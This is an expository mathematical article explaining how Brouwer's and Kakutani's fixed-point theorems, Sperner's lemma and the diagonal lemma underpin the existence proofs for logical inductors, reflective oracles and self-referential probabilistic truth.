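# Brouwer's and Kakutani's fixed-point theorems in logical induction and reflective oracles

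## Why a reasoner that predicts itself needs a fixed point

Logical inductors and reflective oracles are mathematical models of reasoners that can form beliefs about themselves. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises them day by day. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced reflective oracles in 2015 and logical inductors in 2016.

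A system that predicts itself runs into a relative of the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"), so it is not obvious that a logical inductor or a reflective oracle can exist. The existence proofs avoid the paradox by using fixed-point theorems from topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with continuity. The proof for the logical inductor uses Brouwer's theorem, and the proof for the reflective oracle uses an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem.

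### A program that defeats its predictor

Suppose that somebody has built a perfect predictor, which takes the source code of any program that outputs 0 or 1 and returns the digit that the program will output. We can then write a program C (for "contrary") that obtains its own source code, runs the predictor on it, and outputs the digit that the predictor did not return. The predictor is wrong about C whichever digit it returns, so it was not perfect.

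The step in which C obtains its own source code is valid. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, lets a programmer write any program as if it already had access to its own finished text. Programmers call this technique quining.

The argument applies to any predictor that always returns a definite digit and that C can call. A predictor that simulates its input never returns a digit for C, because it simulates C, which runs the predictor, which simulates C again, and so on without end. More computing power does not help either. Computability theorists study "oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. A machine with such an oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict machines that have the same oracle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes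 the usual result as a hierarchy, in which each type of machine can answer questions about the types below it but not about itself.

A reasoner that predicts itself can face the same problem as someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and deliberately build something different. Drawing the map more carefully doesn't help, because each map leads to a different road.

### Consistent predictions as fixed points

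Let f(x) be the outcome that follows when the prediction is x. The prediction comes true exactly when f(x) = x, that is, when x is a fixed point of f. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as the standard of honesty for a forecaster whose forecasts influence events. A report is a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the report is out.

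For the program C, predictions and outcomes both come from the set {0, 1}, with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. The paradox arises because f has no fixed point. Of the four maps from {0, 1} to itself, only this swap lacks one, so no other map produces the paradox with a single yes-or-no prediction. The two constant maps describe programs that output the same digit whatever the prediction, and each has one fixed point. The identity map describes a program that outputs whatever the predictor announces, so both 0 and 1 are fixed points.

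Now suppose the program can flip coins, and the predictor announces a probability x that the program will output 1. A contrary program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If the predictor announces 0.3, the actual probability is 0.7, so the prediction is wrong. If it announces 0.9, the actual probability is 0.1, which is a larger error. If it announces 0.5, the actual probability is also 0.5, so the prediction is correct.

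Any continuous f has a point where the prediction equals the resulting probability. Suppose we graph f in a square, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because f is continuous, its graph has no gaps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

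Let f be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(x) = 0 for some x in [0, 1], and at that x, f(x) = x. For example, if f(x) = 1 − x, then g(x) = 1 − 2x, which is zero at x = 1/2. The yes-or-no version allows only x = 0 and x = 1, so it excludes this fixed point.

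Without continuity, f may have no fixed point. Take a program that reads the announced x and outputs 1 if x is at most 1/2 and 0 if x is greater. The graph of its f stays at 1 up to the midpoint and then drops to 0 without meeting the diagonal, so no announcement is correct. Predicting a probability instead of a yes or no therefore doesn't remove the paradox if a program can compare the exact prediction with a threshold. Both MIRI constructions have to rule this comparison out or blur it. Logical induction admits only traders whose purchases vary continuously with the price, and a reflective oracle may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold.

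### The same argument in the social sciences

Economists faced this problem decades before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can make itself false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied using Brouwer's theorem. The argument about the square is the one-dimensional case of that theorem. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) puts their reasoning in one equation, p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and p is the value that results after people react to it. If R is continuous and bounded, some forecast P* satisfies P* = R(P*) and comes true.

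The economists proved that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera points out that to find it, a forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never know it. Trial and error can also fail. With f(x) = 1 − x, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 and keeps replacing the forecast with the observed result alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. The proof also assumes that R is continuous, but an electorate has a whole number of voters, so real vote shares move in steps and a continuous R is at best a good approximation.

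Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise, and also gives an efficient method for finding the forecasts. The threshold program above shows roughly how randomising helps. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin and announces 0.50 on heads and 0.51 on tails, the program outputs 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Over many rounds, the forecasts average 0.505, close to the average outcome of 0.5. But sorting the record by forecast shows that 0.50 always preceded a 1 and 0.51 always preceded a 0. How good such forecasts are depends on the tests applied to them, and Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass a very wide range of tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Similarly, 1/2 is a correct answer for the contrary program, but it is the least informative forecast one can give for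 a coin toss.

The consistent prediction also need not be unique. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank whose customers read the newspaper. They choose a response curve that makes the actual probability p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper would be right if it published any of these, but the bank's customers would care which one it published. The intermediate value theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not determine which one a forecaster should pick.

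### The diagonal lemma

Programs can refer to themselves by quining. Sentences of arithmetic do it by means of the diagonal lemma, which Kurt Gödel used a special case of in his 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Fix a formal theory F that proves elementary facts about addition and multiplication, and give every formula a code number, so that claims about formulas become claims about numbers. The lemma then applies to any formula A(x) with one free variable, that is, to any property of code numbers that the language can express. There is a sentence D, which one can construct mechanically from A, such that F proves

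D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ stands for the code number of D.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* is short. Substituting a number into a formula is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x has property A". Let k be this formula's code number, and let D be the sentence B(k). Then D is the statement "the sentence that results from putting k into formula number k has property A". But formula number k is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D. So D holds exactly when D has property A, and F can prove this equivalence.

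D, too, is a fixed point of an operation, the one that turns a sentence X into the sentence A(⌜X⌝), if provably equivalent sentences count as equal. The proof constructs this kind of fixed point explicitly and doesn't require continuity. People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A. The main entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, cautions against relying on this description because the lemma establishes only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

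A self-referential sentence need not be contradictory. When A is "not provable in F", the lemma yields Gödel's sentence G, which F proves equivalent to G's own unprovability. If F proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, and therefore prove not-G, so a consistent F does not prove G. Under a slightly stronger assumption, F does not refute G either, so it leaves G undecided. The perfect predictor lacked this option because it had to return 0 or 1. Provability logic, the logic of the phrase "it is provable that", avoids the paradox in this way, without intermediate probabilities. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that its fixed points exist as explicit formulas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*.

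A reasoner that must assign a probability to every sentence in its language must also assign one to sentences about its own probabilities. By the diagonal lemma, these include a sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is below 1/2".

### What the two constructions are for

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. Standard probability theory forbids this, because whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the claim about the digit is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The paper instead treats probabilities as prices in a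 market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A sequence of prices counts as a logical inductor if no trader with limited losses, using a strategy that a computer can generate efficiently, makes unlimited profits against it. This relaxes an older standard of rationality, which requires that no bookmaker be able to construct a set of bets that the reasoner is sure to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the relaxed standard and, among other things, learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. They also call it "ultimately impractical", since it uses its resources inefficiently and may take very long to reach good prices. The algorithm needs a fixed point because traders react to prices, so it has to find prices that withstand the trades those prices cause.

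Reflective oracles began with a question about game theory. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code and predict each other correctly, no pair of choices is stable. For example, if the first plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails, but the first would have foreseen that and played tails too. Classical game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise, but it treats them as special objects outside the world the game describes. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the players to be an ordinary part of that world. Their oracle takes a program M and a number p and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than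 p, where M may call the same oracle.

Suppose a program M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and M would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. The oracle may randomize in this way because M's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2.

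Researchers still use reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses them to give players in repeated games mutually consistent beliefs about one another's strategies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, uses them as the basis for a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with what they will observe.

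The single program M required only one self-consistent number, and the picture of the square was enough to show that one exists. In general, a trader's demand for one sentence can depend on the prices of many others, and a program can ask the oracle about a second program that asks about the first. All the prices, or all the oracle's answer probabilities, must then be consistent simultaneously. The fixed point therefore lies in a space with one dimension for each price or query, and the oracle has infinitely many queries. The intermediate value theorem is not enough to prove that a fixed point exists in such a space.

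## What Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems say and why they hold

Brouwer's theorem extends the argument about the square from a single number to any finite list of numbers. L. E. J. Brouwer published it in 1912.

Let C be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of n-dimensional space, and let f be a continuous function from C to itself. Then f(x) = x for some x in C.

A set in n-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded (it fits inside some large ball) and closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points). It is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The cube [0, 1]ⁿ, whose points are lists of n numbers between 0 and 1, is compact and convex, so Brouwer's theorem applies to every continuous rule that turns one list of n prices or probabilities in that range into another.

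### Why each condition matters

Dropping any one of the conditions can leave a map without a fixed point, and simple examples are enough to show this. *Fixed Point Theorems for Real- and Set-Valued Functions* (Smetak, 2021) goes through the conditions in turn.

Brouwer's theorem needs each of its conditions. Without boundedness, the function x + 1 is a counterexample, since it maps the number line, which is closed and convex, to itself and moves every point. Without closedness, x/2 is a counterexample on the half-open interval (0, 1]. It maps the interval to itself, but its only possible fixed point is 0, which is not in the interval. For convexity, take a flat ring, the points of the plane whose distance from the origin is between 1 and 2, and rotate it by a quarter turn. The rotation fixes only the centre, which lies in the hole. For continuity, the program from the previous section that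 compares the announced probability with 1/2 is a counterexample, since its graph jumps over the diagonal. Finally, f has to map C to itself. The function x + 1 from [0, 2] to [1, 3] is continuous and both intervals are compact and convex, but it has no fixed point.

Smetak notes that the theorem's conclusion holds for any set that one can turn into a ball by a continuous deformation with a continuous inverse, even if the set is not convex. A solid crescent is one example. The ring does not qualify because it has a hole.

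The proofs below use compactness in a different form, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem: every sequence of points in a compact set has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The two maps on non-compact sets show how this can fail. Applying x + 1 repeatedly, starting from 1, gives 2, 3, 4 and so on, which has no convergent subsequence. Applying x/2 instead gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which converges to 0, a point outside the set.

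As in the bank-run example, f may have several fixed points, and the theorem does not single one out.

### Why two dimensions are harder than one

Using the one-dimensional argument twice does not prove the theorem for the unit square. Write f(x, y) = (f₁(x, y), f₂(x, y)). For each y, the function x ↦ f₁(x, y) maps [0, 1] to itself, so it has a fixed point X(y). If X were continuous, a second use of the intermediate value theorem would give a y with f₂(X(y), y) = y. But X(y) can jump as y changes, because two fixed points can merge and disappear, and then the second use fails.

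Arnold (2003), in *Understanding Fixed Point Theorems*, repairs the argument by counting crossings. In the typical case, the graph of f₁ for a given y crosses the diagonal an odd number of times. As y changes a little, the crossings move a little, and they appear or disappear only in pairs. Their number therefore stays odd, and at least one unbroken curve of crossings runs from y = 0 to y = 1, possibly doubling back on the way. Along this curve, f₂ − y starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero, so it equals zero at some point on it, which is a fixed point of f.

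This picture is right for well-behaved functions. For a sufficiently irregular continuous function, the crossings can form a connected set that contains no curve from bottom to top, and a general proof has to handle this case. The proof using Sperner's lemma also depends on a count being odd, but it counts triangles, so it doesn't have to deal with irregular curves.

### Sperner's lemma

Take a triangle with one red, one green and one blue corner. Cut it into smaller triangles that meet only along whole edges or at corners, and colour every corner of every small triangle, following two rules:

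- A point on a side of the large triangle gets one of the two colours at the ends of that side.
- A point in the interior may get any colour.

Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the number of small triangles with corners of all three colours is then odd, so there is at least one.

The proof counts the small triangles' red–green edges, which have one red end and one green end. A three-coloured triangle has exactly one such edge. A triangle with both red and green corners but no third colour has exactly two. Every other triangle has none. If there are T triangles of the first kind and P of the second, counting the edges triangle by triangle gives T + 2P.

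This total counts each red–green edge inside the large triangle twice, because two small triangles share it, and each red–green edge on the boundary once. With I interior edges and B boundary edges,

T + 2P = 2I + B.

A red–green edge on the boundary can lie only on the side between the red and green corners, because each of the other two sides lacks one of these colours. The colour changes an odd number of times along that side, since it starts red and ends green. So B is odd, and by the equation T is odd too.

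The same argument works in n dimensions, with n + 1 colours and with simplices (tetrahedra or their higher-dimensional analogues) instead of triangles. B is then the number of fully coloured simplices on one face. That face has dimension n − 1, so B is odd by the lemma for n − 1 dimensions.

### From coloured triangles to a fixed point

Every point of the large triangle is a weighted average of the three corners. Its weights (r, g, b) on the red, green and blue corners are non-negative and add up to 1. The red corner is (1, 0, 0), and the side opposite it consists of the points with r = 0.

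Let f be a continuous function from the triangle to itself. It takes (r, g, b) to new weights (r′, g′, b′), which also add up to 1. If f moves the point, at least one weight must fall, because the total stays the same. We colour the point red if its red weight falls, green if its green weight falls but its red weight does not, and blue if only its blue weight falls.

This colouring obeys Sperner's rules. At the red corner, the green and blue weights are zero, so only the red weight can fall, and the corner is coloured red. On the side opposite the red corner, the red weight is zero and cannot fall, so no point there is coloured red. The same reasoning applies to the other corners and sides.

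As an example, let f take (r, g, b) to (b, r, g), which rotates an equilateral triangle by a third of a full turn. Joining the midpoints of the sides cuts the triangle into four. The midpoint between the red and green corners, (1/2, 1/2, 0), goes to (0, 1/2, 1/2), so its red weight falls and it is coloured red. The midpoint between green and blue goes from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 0, 1/2) and is coloured green. The midpoint between red and blue goes from (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) and is coloured blue. The central small triangle therefore has corners of all three colours, and it contains the fixed point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The equation also holds, with T, P, I and B all equal to 1.

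For a general f, we repeatedly cut every small triangle into four by joining the midpoints of its sides. Each round halves the side lengths, so after ten rounds they are 1/1024 of the original. If f leaves any corner of a small triangle where it is, that corner is a fixed point and the proof is done. Otherwise, Sperner's lemma gives a three-coloured triangle in every round k. We call its red, green and blue corners uₖ, vₖ and wₖ.

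By compactness, some subsequence of the red corners u₁, u₂, u₃, … converges to a point z of the triangle. The green and blue corners of the same small triangles also converge to z, because the triangles' sizes shrink to zero. At each uₖ, f lowers the red weight, so by continuity the red weight of f(z) is at most the red weight of z. (A strict inequality can become an equality in the limit.) The green corners give the same result for the green weight, and the blue corners for the blue weight. So no weight of f(z) is greater than the corresponding weight of z. Since the weights of each point add up to 1, the corresponding weights are equal, and f(z) = z.

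The result for triangles extends to any other compact convex set C in the plane, such as a square. Let f be a continuous function from C to itself, and let S be a triangle containing C. Let r be the function that takes each point of S to the nearest point of C. It is continuous and leaves the points of C where they are. The function that takes x to f(r(x)) is therefore a continuous function from S to itself, so it has a fixed point x = f(r(x)). Since all values of f lie in C, x lies in C, so r(x) = x and f(x) = x.

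### Why the proof does not compute the point

A computer can find a three-coloured triangle in any given round by checking the triangles one by one. If the triangle is small enough, its corners are nearly fixed, meaning that f hardly moves them, but they can still be far from any true fixed point.

In one dimension, if two neighbouring points have different colours, there is a fixed point between them, because f(x) − x changes sign. But a three-coloured triangle may not contain a fixed point. A point is red whenever its red weight falls, whether or not the other weights fall, so the blue weight can fall at all three corners. If it does, and f is linear across the triangle, the blue weight falls everywhere inside it, so no point there is fixed.

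The proof gets from nearly fixed points to a fixed point by choosing a convergent subsequence. We can choose it by cutting the large triangle into four, keeping a quarter that contains infinitely many of the red corners u₁, u₂, u₃, …, cutting that quarter into four, and so on. At least one quarter must contain infinitely many of them, but a computer can't tell which by computing the corners one after another, because at any point it has computed only finitely many and the later ones could all fall elsewhere.

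A different proof would not remove this gap. Tanaka notes in *Proof of Constructive Version of the Fan-Glicksberg Fixed Point Theorem* that Sperner's lemma has a constructive proof, meaning one that gives a method for finding the object, but that Brouwer's theorem in full generality does not. Any theorem that includes Brouwer's as a special case, such as Kakutani's, therefore has no fully general constructive proof either.

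### Kakutani's theorem

At the threshold, the rule for a reflective oracle allows a range of answer probabilities. Expressing this rule requires a correspondence F, which assigns to each point x a set F(x) of allowed values, because a function assigns only one value to each point. A fixed point of F is a point x that lies in F(x).

Shizuo Kakutani proved the following theorem in 1941. Let C be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of n-dimensional space, and let F assign to each x in C a non-empty, convex subset F(x) of C. If F has a closed graph, then some x in C lies in F(x).

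F has a closed graph if y lies in F(x) whenever xₖ converges to x, yₖ converges to y, and yₖ lies in F(xₖ) for every k. The graph of a continuous function is closed, so Brouwer's theorem is the special case of Kakutani's in which each F(x) contains a single point.

The program M from the previous section, which does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, gives an example. When the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. Let F(q) be the set of answer probabilities that the oracle's rule then allows at the threshold 1/2:

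- F(q) = {1} if q < 1/2,
- F(q) = [0, 1] if q = 1/2,
- F(q) = {0} if q > 1/2.

The graph of F consists of a horizontal line at height 1 for q < 1/2, a vertical segment at q = 1/2, and a horizontal line at height 0 for q > 1/2. Every F(q) is non-empty and convex. The graph is closed because the values of F converge to 1 as q approaches 1/2 from the left and to 0 from the right, and F(1/2) = [0, 1] contains both limits. The graph meets the diagonal only at (1/2, 1/2), so q = 1/2 is the only fixed point.

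If the oracle is not allowed to randomise at the threshold, F(1/2) changes from [0, 1] to {0, 1}. The graph of F is still closed, because F(1/2) still contains both limits, 1 and 0. But {0, 1} is not convex, because it lacks the points between 0 and 1, and F no longer has a fixed point, because 1/2 is not in {0, 1} and no other q is in F(q).

Setting F(1/2) = {1} instead makes every value convex but breaks the closed graph, because 0 is allowed at points just to the right of 1/2 but not at their limit, 1/2 itself. This F is the jumping function of the threshold program, written as a correspondence. Non-emptiness is needed because if every F(x) were empty, convexity and closed graph would hold trivially, but no x could lie in F(x).

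### How Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's

Kakutani's proof, which Smetak works through in detail, applies Brouwer's theorem to continuous functions that approximate F. It uses approximations because there may be no continuous function f with f(x) in F(x) for every x. For the program M, such an f would have to equal 1 to the left of 1/2 and 0 to the right, so it could not be continuous.

Let C be a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex, and cut it into small pieces as before. For each corner v of a piece, choose any point of F(v) as the value at v. If a point in a piece is a weighted average of the corners, give it the same weighted average of the values at those corners. This defines a continuous function from C to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x. This x is a weighted average of the corners of its piece. Because x is fixed, it is also the same weighted average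 of the chosen values, each of which lies in F(v) for a nearby corner v.

We repeat this with finer and finer pieces. By compactness, the fixed points, the weights and the chosen values all converge along some subsequence. The fixed points converge to some z, and so do the corners around them, because the pieces shrink. F has a closed graph, so the limits of the chosen values lie in F(z). Since z is a weighted average of these limits and F(z) is convex, z lies in F(z).

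For the program M, suppose the two corners nearest to 1/2 are 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. The approximating function equals 1 up to the left corner, falls in a straight line to 0 at the right corner, and stays there. However small ε is, the function crosses the diagonal at 1/2, halfway down the slope, so its fixed point is an equal mixture of the allowed values 1 and 0. This mixture is itself an allowed value if F(1/2) is [0, 1], but if F(1/2) is {0, 1}, then 1/2 is not a fixed point of F even though it is a fixed point of every approximation.

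A general compact convex set C fits inside a large simplex S. If r(x) is the point of C nearest to x, the correspondence that assigns F(r(x)) to x has a fixed point in S by the simplex case. This point lies in C because F(r(x)) is a subset of C, so r leaves it unchanged and it is a fixed point of F.

### Infinitely many coordinates

A reflective oracle has an answer probability for each pair of a program and a threshold. There are infinitely many such pairs, so each candidate oracle is a point in the infinite product [0, 1] × [0, 1] × [0, 1] × …, and Kakutani's theorem for n-dimensional space does not apply.

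In infinitely many dimensions, we have to specify what it means for points to converge. In the product topology, a sequence of points converges if each coordinate converges, though different coordinates may converge at very different speeds. A point is near x if it is close to x in some finite number of coordinates, and its remaining coordinates can be anything.

The infinite product of intervals is compact in the product topology by Tychonoff's theorem, by which any product of compact spaces is compact. When the coordinates form a list, there is a short proof that every sequence of points has a convergent subsequence. The sequence has a subsequence along which the first coordinate converges, which in turn has a subsequence along which the second coordinate converges too, and so on. A new sequence can be formed from the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and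 so on. For every k, this new sequence is part of the k-th subsequence from its k-th term on, so its k-th coordinate converges.

Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each published an extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions in 1952. Fallenstein and colleagues cite Fan's paper for their existence proof. In the form given by Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, the conditions are the same as before: C is non-empty, compact and convex, every F(x) is a non-empty convex subset of C, and F has a closed graph. Only the surrounding space is more general. It has to be a locally convex Hausdorff linear topological space, which means that

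- one can add points and multiply them by numbers, and both operations are continuous;
- any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, so a sequence cannot have two limits;
- every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of it.

The space of all infinite lists of real numbers, with the product topology, meets these requirements. For any list x, positive integer m and ε > 0, the lists whose first m coordinates are within ε of those of x form a convex neighbourhood of x.

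Glicksberg's proof reduces the problem to finitely many dimensions, using a technique he credits to H. F. Bohnenblust and Samuel Karlin. For lists of numbers, fix m and call two points close if their first m coordinates differ by at most 1/m. Because C is compact, it contains finitely many points p₁, …, pⱼ such that every point of C is close to at least one of them. Let K be the set of all weighted averages of these points. K lies in C and has finite dimension. For x in K, let G(x) be the set of points in K that are close to some point of F(x). G(x) is non-empty because any point of F(x) is close to one of the pᵢ, and it is convex because F(x) is convex and averages of close points are close. The graph of G is closed because C is compact and the graph of F is closed. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a point xₘ in G(xₘ), which means that xₘ is close to some point zₘ of F(xₘ).

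We do this for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. By compactness, a subsequence of the points xₘ converges to some x in C. In any given coordinate, xₘ and zₘ differ by at most 1/m once m is large enough for the construction to include that coordinate, so the points zₘ converge to x along the same subsequence. Since zₘ lies in F(xₘ) and F has a closed graph, x lies in F(x).

Juliusz Schauder had already extended Brouwer's theorem to normed spaces, in which every point has a length, in 1930, and Andrey Tychonoff extended it to locally convex spaces in 1935. Glicksberg observes that the 1952 theorem includes Tychonoff's as a special case, just as Kakutani's includes Brouwer's.

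### Why the unit ball fails

In n-dimensional space, a set is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded. In infinite dimensions, a closed and bounded set may not be compact, and a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself may have no fixed point. Frigyes Riesz proved that the closed unit ball of a normed space (the points of length at most 1) is compact only if the space has finite dimension.

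In the space of infinite lists of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …) whose squares have a finite sum, the norm ‖x‖ is the square root of that sum. Let eₖ be the list with 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. All these points lie in the unit ball, and any two are √2 apart, so no subsequence of e₁, e₂, e₃, … converges in norm.

Smetak gives a continuous map of this ball to itself without a fixed point:

f(x) = (√(1 − ‖x‖²), x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

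The map f shifts every entry one place to the right and fills the free place with whatever number brings the length to 1. In a fixed point, each entry would equal the next, so all entries would be equal. The only such list whose squares have a finite sum is the list of zeros. But f takes the list of zeros to (1, 0, 0, …), so f has no fixed point.

The same ball is compact in the product topology, where e₁, e₂, e₃, … converges to the list of zeros because each coordinate is 0 from some point on. By the theorem of Fan and Glicksberg, every continuous map from the ball to itself in this topology has a fixed point, so f, which has none, cannot be continuous. Since f takes eₖ to eₖ₊₁, the images of these points also converge to the list of zeros, but f takes the list of zeros to e₁.

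Under a weaker notion of convergence, more sequences converge, which makes it easier for a set to be compact, but a continuous map then has more limits to preserve. The map f fails to be continuous because its first coordinate depends on the length of x, and coordinates arbitrarily far down the list can contribute to that length. A map is continuous in the product topology if each output coordinate depends continuously on only finitely many input coordinates. In the correspondence that Fallenstein and colleagues construct, the conditions likewise tie each output coordinate to at most three input coordinates.

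### When sequences are enough

Fallenstein and colleagues use sequences to verify that the graph is closed, as in the definition above. Glicksberg's definition uses nets, also called directed systems, which generalise sequences by allowing index sets much larger than the natural numbers. The difference matters in some spaces, where a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences without being closed.

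An example is the product of uncountably many intervals, one for every real number. Let A be the set of points with at most countably many non-zero coordinates. (A set is countable if its members can be arranged in a list.) If a sequence of points in A converges, its limit is also in A, because only countably many coordinates are non-zero in any of the sequence's points. But A is not closed. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is outside A, but each of its neighbourhoods restricts only finitely many coordinates and so contains a point of A that has 1 in those coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The point with all coordinates 1 is therefore the limit of a net in A, but not of any sequence in A.

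This cannot happen with a countable number of coordinates. One can then define the distance between two points x and y of the product as

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁|/2 + |x₂ − y₂|/4 + |x₃ − y₃|/8 + …,

and a sequence converges in this distance exactly when every coordinate converges. Wherever a distance defines the topology, a set that contains the limits of its convergent sequences is closed. A program is a finite text, so one can list all programs, and one can also list all rational thresholds and all pairs of a program and a threshold. The space of candidate oracles therefore has countably many coordinates, and a check with sequences is enough to establish the closed graph.

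## A probability of truth that can speak about itself

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, brought Kakutani's theorem into this line of work two years before reflective oracles. It shows that a formal language can contain a symbol for the probability of its own sentences, provided that its statements about those probabilities may be wrong by an infinitely small amount. Yudkowsky (2013) explains the motive in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. A mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound, so an AI that approved each new version of its own code by proof would have to rely on a slightly weaker system each time. Christiano hoped to avoid this loss by assigning probabilities where proof gives no answer.

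### Tarski's theorem

A truth predicate for a language is a formula True(x) such that True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ holds for every sentence φ of the language. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that the language of arithmetic contains no such formula. If it did, the diagonal lemma applied to "not True(x)" would give a sentence L with

L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

But True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L holds too, so L would be equivalent to its own negation. Gödel's sentence leads to no such contradiction because a sentence can be true without being provable, whereas L and True(⌜L⌝) must have the same truth value. The same argument applies to every richer language that can express arithmetic.

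MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the paper's introduction on two standard responses. One is a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate for the languages below it. The other lets sentences like L be neither true nor false. Christiano and colleagues found the second unsatisfying because such a language cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and many sentences of interest become undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

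Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, argues against keeping self-referential sentences out of the language, partly because ordinary circumstances can produce them. Suppose Alice's insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot hide what she thinks. Then she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2.

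### Coherence and reflection

We start with a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, whose language has names for the rational numbers, and add a new function symbol Pr to the language. We can now write sentences such as Pr(⌜φ⌝) < 1/2, which we want to read as "φ has probability below 1/2". The axioms of T do not contain Pr, so nothing yet fixes its meaning.

Let P be a valuation, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of the enlarged language. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and we consider only worlds whose true sentences are logically consistent. P is coherent if some probability distribution over these worlds makes P(φ), for every φ, the total probability of the worlds in which φ is true. This holds exactly when

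- P assigns 1 to every tautology,
- P assigns the same number to logically equivalent sentences,
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ.

The draft had a different second condition, that contradictions have probability 0. Commenters on *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide to the paper, noticed that the draft's conditions did not even guarantee that φ ∧ ψ and ψ ∧ φ have the same probability.

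We can recover the distribution from a P that meets the three conditions by building a world at random. We go through a list of all sentences and declare each one true with the probability that P gives it conditional on the choices so far, and false otherwise. A contradictory set of choices has probability 0, so the result is consistent, and the third condition ensures that φ is declared true with probability P(φ).

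Coherence does not connect the symbol Pr with the valuation P. The reflection principle does. For every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) = 0.3, for example, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, to the statement that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on for every open interval with rational endpoints containing 0.3. P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) equals 0.3. Since a and b may lie outside [0, 1], the principle also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1.

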